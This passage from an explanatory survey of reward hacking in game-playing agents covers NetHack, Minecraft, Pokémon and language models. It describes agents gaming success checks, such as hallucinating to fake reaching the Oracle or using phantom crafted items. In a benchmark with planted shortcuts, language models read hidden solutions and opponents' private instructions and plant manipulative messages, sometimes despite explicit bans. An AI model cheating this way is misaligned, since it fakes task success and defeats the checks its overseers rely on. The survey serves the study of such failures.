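The simulator had the fault from the first episode. Seekers had an incentive to learn to exploit it only once the hiders had blocked every easier strategy, and by then hundreds of millions of episodes gave them many chances to discover it by accident.

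Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that systems with several learning agents fail in more complicated ways than systems with one. Each agent relies on a simplified model of the others, which becomes outdated as they change. Manheim suspects that self-play is especially risky because a program's mistakes affect the games it then learns from.

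Another experiment by Baker and colleagues shows how hard it can be to steer such a contest with penalties. Three hiders had to protect food from two seekers, and the researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers write that this completely surprised them.

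The hiders learned to trap the seekers whether or not they lost points for going near the outer walls, but this penalty affected how they did it and how soon they learned. In the first version, the penalty applied only after the preparation period, and the hiders needed about 70 billion samples of experience to learn the trick. Without the penalty, they needed half as many. When it applied throughout the episode, they needed twice as many, and they learned to stay in the centre and push the seekers away with a long box.

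A single environment has a limited number of exploits. Baker and colleagues doubt that their hide-and-seek environment would produce a seventh stage of strategy, and some versions produced fewer than six. When they removed the walls and kept everything else random, the agents learned to lock the ramps and did not go on to learn surfing.

Competition can also suppress an exploit if the other side can learn a defence. Hiders made surfing harder by locking the boxes, without any change to the simulator. Seekers had no defence against hiders who ran away for ever, so the researchers had to intervene. In SMAC and in the 2017 StarCraft experiments, the opponent was a fixed program that couldn't learn, so only the designers could close the loopholes.

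## NetHack, Minecraft and Pokémon Red

The hide-and-seek agents received a reward at every step once the seekers could move. In long games such as NetHack, Minecraft and Pokémon Red, an agent may have to act for hours before it achieves anything its designers care about.

Random play almost never reaches such a goal, which is one reason designers fall back on game score and shaping rewards. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, wanted an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things from them. This usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The agent must first collect a log, which requires attacking a tree for 60 steps in a row. If it presses the attack button at random half of the time, its chance of making 60 attacks in a row is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

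Discounting is another reason. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues trained agents with a discount factor of 0.997 to play the opening of the 1996 Game Boy game. Skilled human players need about 11,000 steps to reach Cerulean City, the site of the second major battle. At the start of the game, a reward for arriving there would be worth 0.997¹¹⁰⁰⁰ of its full value, less than one part in 100 trillion.

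NetHack researchers mostly used the game's score as the reward. In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and the Pokémon Red researchers rewarded them for seeing new places or healing the team. In all three games, some agents collected these rewards without making the intended progress.

### Playing for the median in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world with text characters. To win, the player must descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and carry it back to the surface, which players call ascending. The dungeon is different in every game, and death is permanent. A winning game lasts hundreds of thousands of steps.

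*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) turned NetHack into a set of reinforcement learning tasks. In the main task, the reward is the increase in the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a new level.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a NetHack competition that the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted in 2021. Teams could train an agent or write one by hand. The organisers ranked entries by the number of games in which they ascended (won), then by median score, then by mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

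Score partly reflects skill. The average score in a sample of 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million, while the best program in the competition had a median score of 5,300, just above a beginner's level. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with a low score.

The ranking encouraged two behaviors that had little to do with winning. Some programs kept their characters on the top levels of the dungeon, where monsters are less dangerous. This protected weak characters, but characters that don't explore run out of food, and many died after fainting from hunger. Other programs stopped playing once they had enough points. Quitting was the most common recorded ending for five of the eight finalists, and accounted for up to 46% of endings.

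An invented example shows how a program could quit its best games early without lowering its median score. Suppose its five games would score 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 points, giving a median of 5,000. If the program quits the two best games at 6,000 points, the mean falls from 17,600 to 4,000 but the median doesn't change. Quitting also saves time, and in the final round each program had about a day to play 4,096 games. The competition assigned each character's profession, so a program could rise in the ranking by improving the results of weak characters such as tourists and healers, not by taking strong ones further.

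Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents learned to camp on early levels and kill monsters repeatedly, but "learned" is misleading for many of the entries. The top three programs were entirely hand-written. The best entry in the neural-network category was one of those that seemed to stay on the first level, but it used a network only for fighting and followed hand-written rules for exploring. In these cases, people optimised the proxy by choosing rules that scored well. The organisers blamed the metric and suggested awarding credit for particular achievements instead.

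Agents that did learn from the score distorted the game in other ways. In *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an agent trained on the score rushed down the dungeon to earn points for reaching new levels and collecting their gold, although it was too weak for the monsters there. It also killed its pet in 99.4% of games. Each player starts with a pet that helps in fights, but killing it earns points, and a living pet kills monsters that the player could have killed for points.

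Researchers have since changed how they measure progress. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains its agents on score, but its main measure is a scale from the BALROG benchmark, derived from recordings of human games. According to *Revisiting the NetHack Learning Environment*, no approach had made significant progress towards completing NetHack, partly because the software hides much of the game from agents and restricts what they can do.

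### Hallucinating the Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues wanted to give NetHack agents some common sense about which events are promising. NetHack often displays a short message, such as "The door opens." For their system, Motif, the researchers showed pairs of these messages to the language model Llama 2 and asked which was the better sign of progress. They then trained a reward model on the answers for about 500,000 pairs, using the same preference formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari. They did not update this model while the agent trained.

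To prevent loops, Motif divides the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the current game, so a message earns an eighth of its value the second time and a 27th the third time. When the researchers removed this division, the agent got caught in endless loops. The language model favoured picking up and using armour and weapons, but the agent had no actions for using them in that task, so it kept pursuing a goal it could not achieve.

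With the division in place, a Motif agent trained only on the language model's preferences reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and it killed its pet in only about a third of games.

The researchers then tried the Oracle task, in which the agent has to reach a character called the Oracle who lives somewhere between levels five and nine. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Agents trained on the sum of the task's reward and Motif's reward succeeded about 30% of the time. (Dharna and colleagues give 40%.) But when Klissarov and colleagues looked at how these agents played, they found that they almost never left the first level. The agents did the following:

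1. They stayed alive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster, appeared.
2. They killed the mold and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. They stood next to another monster without attacking it.
4. They waited until the monster looked like the Oracle.

In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees each monster as a random one that keeps changing. The task's success check used the same display. D'Oro, who co-led the work, explains in the post *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack* that the check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent's symbol on the map. It didn't account for the dungeon level or whether the character was hallucinating.

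NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so the agent could wait a long time for a hallucinated monster to look like the Oracle. If each kind is equally likely to appear, the agent needs about 137 changes of appearance for a 30% chance, and a weak character would probably not survive that many turns beside a real monster. The agent avoided this danger by pressing Enter, which changes the hallucination without advancing game time.

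The flaw was in the hand-written success check, so this case belongs with the environment flaws. The reward model was not at fault, although the researchers had frozen it. D'Oro calls the case wireheading, a term for when an agent gets its reward by acting on the signal instead of the world. The agent did corrupt the information the check relied on, but it did so through an ordinary feature of the game, without changing the check's code.

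Earlier agents had not found the trick because they had no reason to take any of the steps that lead to it. These are the results for each kind of training:

| Reward | Behaviour on the Oracle task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learns nothing and never succeeds |
| Motif's reward only | Explores and fights sensibly but never finds the Oracle |
| Both | Succeeds about 30% of the time, by hallucinating |
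| Both, with a reworded prompt for the language model | Goes down the dungeon to find the Oracle |

The task reward arrives only after success, so it gives an agent no credit for surviving, killing a mold or eating a corpse. With Motif's reward, the agent learned to survive and fight. That reward may also have encouraged eating, because messages offering a corpse to eat were among those the reward model rated most highly. But it alone gave the agent no reason to stand next to a monster and wait. The researchers call this misalignment by composition, because two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour produced unwanted behaviour when added together.

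Another possible reason is that the standard software did not let agents eat most of the food they carried. Klissarov and colleagues fixed this for their experiments, which may have helped their agents live long enough to meet a yellow mold.

The language model had to make nearly the same judgement under the reworded prompt, which used "messages" instead of "descriptions" and included a request for a comment on uncertainty. The rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task, but on the Oracle task it determined whether the agent looked for the Oracle or for a hallucinogen, which nobody could have predicted by reading the two prompts.

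The researchers also made a version of the task in which success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Motif still solved it sometimes, though less often. The agent could therefore do the task without hallucinating, and hallucinating was probably just the easier way to earn the reward.

### Phantom items in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues also relied on human knowledge, but took it from videos. People have posted an enormous amount of Minecraft play online. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so an agent can't copy the players directly.

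The researchers first paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse. A neural network trained on 1,962 hours of this play learned to identify a player's action from the frames before and after it, and got 90.6% of key presses right. The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second network on that video to predict a player's next action from the preceding frames. This second network, the general model, could play Minecraft at a basic level without any reward.

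They trained it further with reinforcement learning, in episodes of ten minutes. The reward covered the items that a player needs on the way to a diamond pickaxe, up to a fixed quantity of each:

| Item | Number rewarded | Points each |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 |
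| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 |

The design guards against some kinds of reward hacking. An agent can earn at most one point from logs, however many trees it cuts down, and the small values for bulk items stop it from making planks forever. Diamond rewards have no limit because the researchers wanted the agent to keep mining.

The limits didn't protect against a bug in the game's recipe book. According to Dharna and colleagues, if a player clicks on an item in the book and closes the inventory before the materials move into place, the item still appears in the inventory. The game uses up no materials and records no crafting, and the player can't use the item. But the reward depended on what appeared in the inventory, so a crafting table produced by the bug earned the same point as a real one.

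A player with only a phantom table can't progress, because they need a real one to make a wooden pickaxe and the pickaxe to mine stone for better tools. In the full reward list, the items that depend on a table are worth 20 points, not counting diamonds. An agent that could use a table well would therefore earn far more by making a real one.

An agent that can't yet use a table gains little from making one. Suppose it completes the real recipe with probability p and then earns F further points on average, while the glitch always works. Ignoring discounting, the real recipe is better only if

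p(1 + F) > 1

If p is one half, F has to be more than 1. Early in training, F is close to zero, so the agent learns to use the glitch. It then never has a real table, so it can't learn what one is good for. Like the StarCraft II agents that lifted their buildings out of reach, it is stuck with a worse result than it could achieve, but it got there through a fault in the environment.

The problem did not appear when the researchers started from their early-game model. This was the general model after extra training on videos of people's first minutes in a new world, when players regularly make tables and simple tools. The researchers suspected that these habits made the agent likely enough to craft properly and then benefit from it. In the formula, both p and F started higher.

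The training method also helped preserve such habits. It penalized the agent for choosing actions with very different probabilities from those of the starting model, and gradually reduced the penalty during training. Without this penalty, the early-game agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

However, the early-game model was not dramatically better at crafting before reinforcement learning began. In an hour of play, the general model made 0.19 crafting tables on average, and the early-game model made 2.5 times as many. That is about one table every 32 ten-minute episodes for the general model and one every 13 for the early-game model. A third starting model, trained on recordings of people building houses, made 213 times as many tables as the general model, yet in early tests it led to worse results than the early-game model did. A habit of making tables therefore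 can't explain the whole difference in performance.

Sources also disagree somewhat about how much harm the glitch did. Dharna and colleagues report that agents trained directly from the general model failed to learn even what they needed for a wooden pickaxe. In the main results of Baker and colleagues, such an agent learned to mine iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe and so a real crafting table. Baker and colleagues say it stopped there because the general model was too unlikely to smelt the ore. The two accounts may describe different training runs.

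The agent that started from the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal made them in 57% and 12% of episodes, respectively.

Rewarding the game's record of crafting events instead of the contents of the inventory would have removed the incentive to use the glitch.

### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, the player walks from town to town, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight. Peter Whidden, an independent researcher, trained an agent to play the game, and a 2023 video about the project drew more than 7.5 million views.

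Whidden's first reward was for novelty. The program kept a collection of shrunken images of the screen. At each step it compared the current screen x with the stored screens x₁, x₂ and so on, and gave a reward if even the closest one was different enough:

reward if min d(x, xᵢ) > τ

Here d measures the difference between two images and τ is a threshold. The program then added the new screen to the collection, so the agent could not earn the reward again by returning to the same view.

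This quickly got the agent out of the starting room, but then it stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that this area had animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their movements kept combining into new screens, and watching them was an easier way to earn rewards than walking to the next town.

Suppose the water has 8 positions, the flowers have 4, and each of two people can stand on any of 30 squares. The screen can then show 8 × 4 × 30 × 30 = 28,800 different images while the agent stands still.

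Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that small movements no longer counted as something new. The agent then explored the rest of the map. With invented figures for how much of the image changes, the effect is as follows:

| Change on the screen | Difference | Rewarded if τ = 1% | Rewarded if τ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and water move | 3% | Yes | No |
| A person walks past | 5% | Yes | No |
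| The agent enters a new street | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| The agent enters a cave passage like an earlier one | 8% | Yes | No |

The last row shows that with a high threshold, some new places look too much like old ones to count. A threshold on the image can work only if real progress changes the screen more than the scenery does, which was usually the case in Pokémon Red.

### The noisy TV problem

Dharna and colleagues describe the flower-watching as an instance of the noisy TV problem. In the usual version, a network predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward is the size of the prediction error. Unfamiliar places are hard to predict, so the agent should explore them, and the error should shrink as they become familiar. But if the agent finds a television that shows random images, the error never shrinks, and the agent keeps being rewarded for watching.

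Suppose that the television shows either black or white at random, which the agent records as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is then always 0.25. Suppose also that the error in a new room is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on. From the fifth visit onwards, the television pays better than the room:

| Visit | Error in the room | Error at the television | Improvement in the room by the next visit | Improvement at the television |
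|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and, in the same year, suggested rewarding the reduction in error instead. With the second reward, the agent earns nothing for watching the television because its predictions don't improve, as the last two columns of the table show.

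*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a noisy television in a simulated maze. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The study also shows why researchers keep using such rewards. Rewarded only for prediction error, agents learned to play many Atari games and got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The researchers suggest that this works because game designers keep players interested by introducing new things as they advance. But curiosity doesn't always serve the game's goal, even without a television. In a two-player version of Pong, two curious agents learned to keep up rallies, which gave them plenty to predict but won no points.

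One defence is to measure errors only in the parts of the scene that the agent's actions can affect. This would probably have removed the reward for Whidden's water and flowers, which move whatever the agent does. The defence fails if the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then change the channel.

Potential-based shaping is another defence. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes television-watching as reward hacking and proposes using the prediction error as the potential, so that an agent gains no net reward by turning towards the television and away again.

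*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new reward based on learning progress but still describes reliable exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues treat reward hacking as a general side effect of exploration rewards in games, since the agent may pursue the added reward at the expense of the game's own.

### Healing, exploring and fighting

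Whidden later worked with Pleines and colleagues on a Pokémon Red agent that rewards new map positions instead of new screens. Moving flowers can't earn anything under this rule. The agent's reward has four parts:

| Reward for | Amount |
|---|---|
| An event, such as an important battle or a step in the story | 2 |
| A new position on the map | 0.005 |
| Regaining health | 2.5 × the share of full health regained, added up over the team |
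| Stronger Pokémon | 0.5 per level up to a team total of 22, then 0.125 |

The lower rate for later levels is meant to discourage the agent from repeatedly fighting weak wild Pokémon. The healing reward has no such limit. Like the arrow reward in the boat race, it gives credit for a gain but no penalty for a loss.

Restoring one Pokémon from nearly no health to full health earns almost 2.5 points, which is more than an event earns and about as much as reaching 500 new map positions. An episode is initially limited to 10,240 steps, and each event adds 2,048 more. If an agent could let one Pokémon lose nearly all its health and then fully restore it every 200 steps, it would collect about 128 points within the initial limit, as much as it would earn from 64 events.

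Pleines and colleagues found that agents exploited this reward when they began the game with Bulbasaur, one of three possible first Pokémon. These agents beat the first gym leader, Brock, and reached the cave of Mt. Moon in 94% of episodes, but none got through to Cerulean City. The other agents reached the city in 53% to 93% of episodes. Bulbasaur soon learns a move that drains health from its opponent, and the other two don't, which may be why the reward caused trouble only with Bulbasaur.

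As with the shields in StarCraft II, subtracting points for each loss of health would remove the net gain from losing health and then healing. The agent would lose points in every hard fight but regain them by healing afterwards.

The agents' behavior was sensitive to the size of the exploration reward. Without the reward, they achieved none of the milestones and hardly got beyond the first town. When the researchers multiplied it by ten, the agents did little but explore and rarely beat Brock. They avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking.

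At the normal rate, an event is worth as much as 400 new positions, so an agent that needs 100 steps to win an important battle earns more by fighting than by walking. At ten times that rate, the event is worth only 40 new positions, and the agent can earn more by spending those 100 steps walking if there is enough unexplored ground nearby. Agents that did so were following the reward correctly, and the fault was in the rate the researchers had set.

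Pleines and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random starting conditions. The results varied widely, so the complete failure of the Bulbasaur agents at Mt. Moon is more informative than small differences between the other agents. They suggest replacing the reward for new positions with a more advanced one, such as a reward for prediction error. The results might then depend less on the size of the reward, but the problem of the flowers could return.

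They also point out that their agents might have exploited the Game Boy's random numbers. These depend on the player's button presses, so the same presses always lead to the same result. Speedrunners use this to control supposedly random events, and an agent could memorise a sequence that catches a strong Pokémon at the first attempt. Pressing random buttons at the start of each episode would make this harder, though the Atari experiments suggest that a random start alone is weak protection.

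Some agents in Pokémon Red repeat actions without exploiting a reward. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that agents often fall into loops of actions, open menus repeatedly or wander without making progress. The system detects and discourages such loops while training agents to leave the player's house, reach the tall grass and win the first rival battle. By the earlier distinction, an agent that opens menus without earning any reward is stuck rather than reward hacking, unlike the Bulbasaur agents.

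## Language models playing chess, puzzles and Pokémon

The Pokémon Red agents that Pleines and colleagues trained had to learn by trial and error what a battle was. A language model such as Claude or GPT-5 starts with far more knowledge, because its training text includes rule books, walkthroughs and discussions of how people cheat. Without being trained on the specific game, it receives written instructions, such as "win the game", and a description or picture of the current situation, then replies with its next action.

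In the Atari and Minecraft cases, training reinforced a shortcut over many episodes. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it plays, so the points it earns don't change its policy. But it can find a shortcut by reading or reasoning, sometimes within a single game, and its written reasoning may show why it used the shortcut.

The exploits available to a model also depend on its harness, the program that passes it observations and carries out the actions it chooses. Some harnesses let the model do little more than press buttons. Others provide tools for reading and writing files, which may include the game's code or the answer to a puzzle. The Atari agents had only a joystick, so they could trigger a bug only by playing.

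### Chess with access to the code

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues studied chess play by reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), Bondarenko's team gave the agent access to the full codebase and used a language model to evaluate the records of its play. This access may let an agent win by interfering with the game instead of finding better moves.

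One objection is that such a setup invites the behaviour, because an agent that is given the code and told to win may treat the code as part of the task. If so, the experiment shows that the agent will use whatever it has access to, but not that it would still do so if this were forbidden.

Roth and colleagues faced the same objection in a larger study that also tested explicit bans. They wanted to cover more than one game, unlike the chess study, and to avoid its use of a language model as judge, which can be unreliable and expensive.

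### Planted shortcuts in 21 text games

Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds a simulated file system to an existing collection of text games. The researchers planted shortcuts in it, and software automatically records when an agent uses one. There are four kinds:

| Shortcut | What the software counts as a hack |
|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Opening a file that contains the answer |
| Planted bug | Exploiting a fault in the game's code, which the agent can read |
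| Opponent's instructions | Opening a file that contains the other player's private instructions |
| Messages to the opponent | Writing to a file whose text appears in what the other player sees |

The first two apply to 13 single-player games, such as Wordle and Sudoku, and the other two to eight two-player games, mostly negotiations. Twelve models played each game in five runs. A run consisted of three games in a row, and the model remembered the earlier ones. The hack rate is the share of runs with at least one hack:

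| Model | Hidden solution | Planted bug | Reading instructions | Writing messages | Average hack rate | Wins in games without a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| gemma-4-31b-it | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% | 48.3% |
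| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| kimi-k2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| qwen3.6-plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% | 22.7% | 51.5% |
| gpt-5-codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 23.3% | 52.6% |
| glm-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| grok-4.1-fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% | 50.7% |
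| Average | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% | 52.1% |

On average, 17.2% of the three-game runs included a hack. The rate per game is therefore between about 5.7%, if each hacked run had only one hacked game, and 17.2%, if all three were hacked.

How often a model takes one shortcut doesn't reliably predict how often it takes another. In the two-player games, glm-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs, but it opened the hidden solution in only 10% of the relevant single-player runs. For o3, the rates were 0% and 29.1%. Skill at the games doesn't explain the differences between models. When playing without hacks, claude-sonnet-4.6 was the strongest player and gemma-4-31b-it the weakest, but their average hack rates were nearly the same.

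The column for planted bugs needs the most caution, because a model can trigger some of them by accident. In the Minesweeper game, for example, revealing a square a second time shows where the mines are. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models may trigger bugs unintentionally. This may partly explain why gemma-4-31b-it and gpt-5.4-mini have rates of 36% and 40% for bugs and zero for everything else. The average over the other three shortcuts is 0.6% for claude-sonnet-4.6 and 27.3% for grok-4.1-fast, a much wider gap than in the overall averages.

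The samples are small. Five of the games have a planted bug, so each model's rate for bugs is based on about 25 runs, and one more hack would raise it by 4 percentage points. The overall averages have a standard error of roughly 2 to 4 points. The gap between gpt-5.4 and grok-4.1-fast is therefore much too large to be explained by chance, but repeating the test could easily change the order of the four models with the lowest rates.

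### Harder games and harder hacks

Roth and colleagues then varied the conditions for five of the models. In one experiment they made three games harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks in Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games.

Tower of Hanoi shows how the incentive changes. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The planted bug lets the player ignore the size rule. The player can then move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination and put the others on top, which takes 2n − 1 moves:

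| Disks | Fewest moves within the rules | Fewest moves with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 |
| 7 | 127 | 13 |

The bug saves two moves with three disks and 114 with seven. A longer solution also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so the bug becomes more useful as solving the puzzle within the rules becomes less reliable.

In a Wordle experiment with six levels, models hacked less often as the shortcut became harder to find. The easiest level gave the location of the solution file in the model's instructions, and the hardest encrypted the file and put the key elsewhere. Qwen3.6-plus and kimi-k2.5 opened the file every time when the instructions gave its location and never when they had to look for it. A low hack rate can therefore mean that a model doesn't look for shortcuts, even though it would use one it came across.

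Hacking also didn't always help. Reading a hidden solution reliably improved the models' results, but some models triggered a planted bug and couldn't use it to win.

### Prohibitions and threats

The test of explicit bans used three kinds of instructions. The first only told the model to win, the second also told it to follow the rules, and the third forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. All five models hacked less often with each successive kind of instruction, but hack rates did not reach zero even under the explicit ban.

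This result is the best answer to the objection that the setup invites hacking. Unclear instructions do seem to cause some of the ordinary hacking, since clearer ones reduced the rate. They can't explain the hacks that remained under the ban, although the models may have triggered some of the planted bugs by accident.

Pressure had less effect than the researchers expected. They tested every model with three kinds of instructions. The first only told the model to win, the second promised rewards and punishments, and the third also warned that another model would replace it if it lost. Hack rates changed little, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure. Each model played 30 games with each kind of instruction, which gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points at a hack rate of 30%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the two-player games, describing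 the opponent as weak or highly capable also made little difference.

### Hacking again after the first time

In another experiment, three models each played 20 runs of ten Wordle games. They often played several games before they first opened the solution file. After that, they almost always opened it in later games.

Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but the model may hack again simply because it already knows where the file is, which makes the next hack easier. Suppose that in half of the runs the model finds the file in the first game and uses it in all ten, while in the other half it never finds the file. The hack rate after an earlier hack is then 100%, compared with 50% overall, even if the first hack didn't weaken the model's restraint. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling a model where the file is without letting it hack first, and comparing it with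 a model that had found and used the file.

Under either explanation, a model that remembers its earlier games can discover a strategy once and keep using it without further training.

### Curiosity or cheating?

Opening a file is weaker evidence of cheating than using what it contains. The instructions said that the models had access to a file system and, in two-player games, that it stored notes and summaries of past matches, so a model could open the wrong file while looking around. Roth and colleagues accept that they can't always tell whether a hack was intentional.

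The researchers left the instructions ambiguous on purpose, because instructions for real tasks rarely list everything an agent must not do. They cite the repetition and the models' written reasoning as evidence that many hacks were deliberate. In Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote that it could "cheat" by ignoring the rules. In a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini read its opponent's private instructions, learned that the opponent needed only 50 cents, and proposed to keep the other $1.50. In another game, Gemini planned to write a message that would make the opponent accept any offer, even an offer of nothing.

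In one recorded Wordle game, Gemini was less consistent about rejecting shortcuts. It found a bug that would have revealed letters of the secret word and rejected it because using it would break the rules, but then investigated where the game stored the word. The model may have treated the two shortcuts differently because Wordle's rules specify what counts as a valid guess but don't mention files.

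These are environment flaws, in the terms used for earlier cases. The reward correctly recorded a win, but the environment let the agent win without solving the puzzle or outplaying the opponent. Unlike the agents that found bugs in Q\*bert, the models could read the rules they were breaking.

### Losing on purpose in Pokémon

Models have had fewer opportunities of this kind in the public Pokémon runs. The best-known early run used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a harness by David Hershey, an Anthropic employee. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an April 2025 comparison, the harness showed the model annotated screenshots and some values from the game's memory, and turned its replies into button presses. It also let the model keep notes and used a second copy of Claude as a critic. The model could act on the game only through ordinary commands.

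Claude nevertheless began trying to lose battles on purpose to get out of Mt. Moon, the cave on the way to Cerulean City. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out" and returns to the last Pokémon Center visited. Claude blacked out once by accident and wrongly concluded that it had reappeared on the far side of the cave. As justismills recounts in *The blackout strategy*, it recorded Mt. Moon as cleared, and the critic reinforced the mistake. Whenever Claude found itself in the cave again, it tried to black out. It saved the plan in a file named "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and sacrificed its whole team at least eight times in a row.

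Observers disagreed about what to call this. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* described it as one of the model's more novel solutions, and noted that Claude then deleted its notes on the cave because it wrongly believed it had got through. Some viewers called it misalignment. Justismills attributed it to confusion, and blamed a note-taking system that can lead Claude to treat one wrong guess as an established fact.

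Justismills's reading fits the evidence best. Blacking out is an ordinary rule of the game and a legitimate way for a lost player to leave a cave, so Claude did not bypass anything. But blacking out earned no badge and brought the player no closer to Cerulean City, so it raised neither a score nor any outside measure of progress. Under the definition used for the earlier cases, Claude was stuck rather than reward hacking. Murphy's program also wasted lives in Bubble Bobble, but those deaths counted as progress under its objective, while Claude's blackouts counted as progress only in its own mistaken notes.

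Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same strategy in Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project by an independent developer. It adds that each blackout halves the player's money, so eight in a row would leave less than 0.5% of it if the player earned nothing in between. The report attributes the strategy to "context poisoning", in which false statements spread through the summaries and goals that the model keeps rereading. When a harness compresses its history every 100 turns, a mistake can stay in the summaries long after the evidence against it is gone.

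The models have left difficult areas in several ways, including losing on purpose. When Gemini's team was low on health, its reasoning repeatedly returned to healing or escaping, often with Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. During these periods it sometimes stopped using its route-finding tool. Viewers of Claude's later runs describe a similar problem in comments on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026). They say Claude used Dig when it got confused in a cave, which reset the puzzles and erased hours of progress. These escapes were within the rules but worked against the model's goal.

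An unusual solution can also be good play. On a sloping road in Pokémon Blue, Gemini got stuck on a square because the harness entered button presses too slowly for it to walk away. It tried other methods for four hours before it escaped with Fly, an ordinary move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. *Gemini 2.5* points out that this trap can't occur in the normal game, so the model can't have learned the solution from a walkthrough.

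### Finishing the game

Models have since finished several Pokémon games:

| Model | Game | Reasoning steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | 106,505 |
| o3 | Red | 18,184 |
| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 |

The figures for the two runs of Red come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, and the others come from *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, a post based on long observation of Claude's runs. GPT-5.1 took 108 hours to finish Crystal, about three times as long as a human player. Claude did not finish Red until May 2026, with Opus 4.7.

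These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because a step can contain different numbers of button presses and the harnesses give different amounts of help. In its first successful run, Gemini had a written map that filled in as it explored, and specialised copies of the model for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Its developer changed the harness during the run and said people shouldn't treat it as a benchmark. Claude's harness was simpler, and Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one building because it kept ignoring a key on the floor.

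The models also know a lot about Pokémon from their training text, which both helps and misleads them. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for a drink called Tea to give to a guard, but the item exists only in later remakes of the game. In a second run, the developer told the model to play as if it had never seen Pokémon, which prevented some of these mistakes but may have deprived it of useful knowledge.

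### Unfamiliar games

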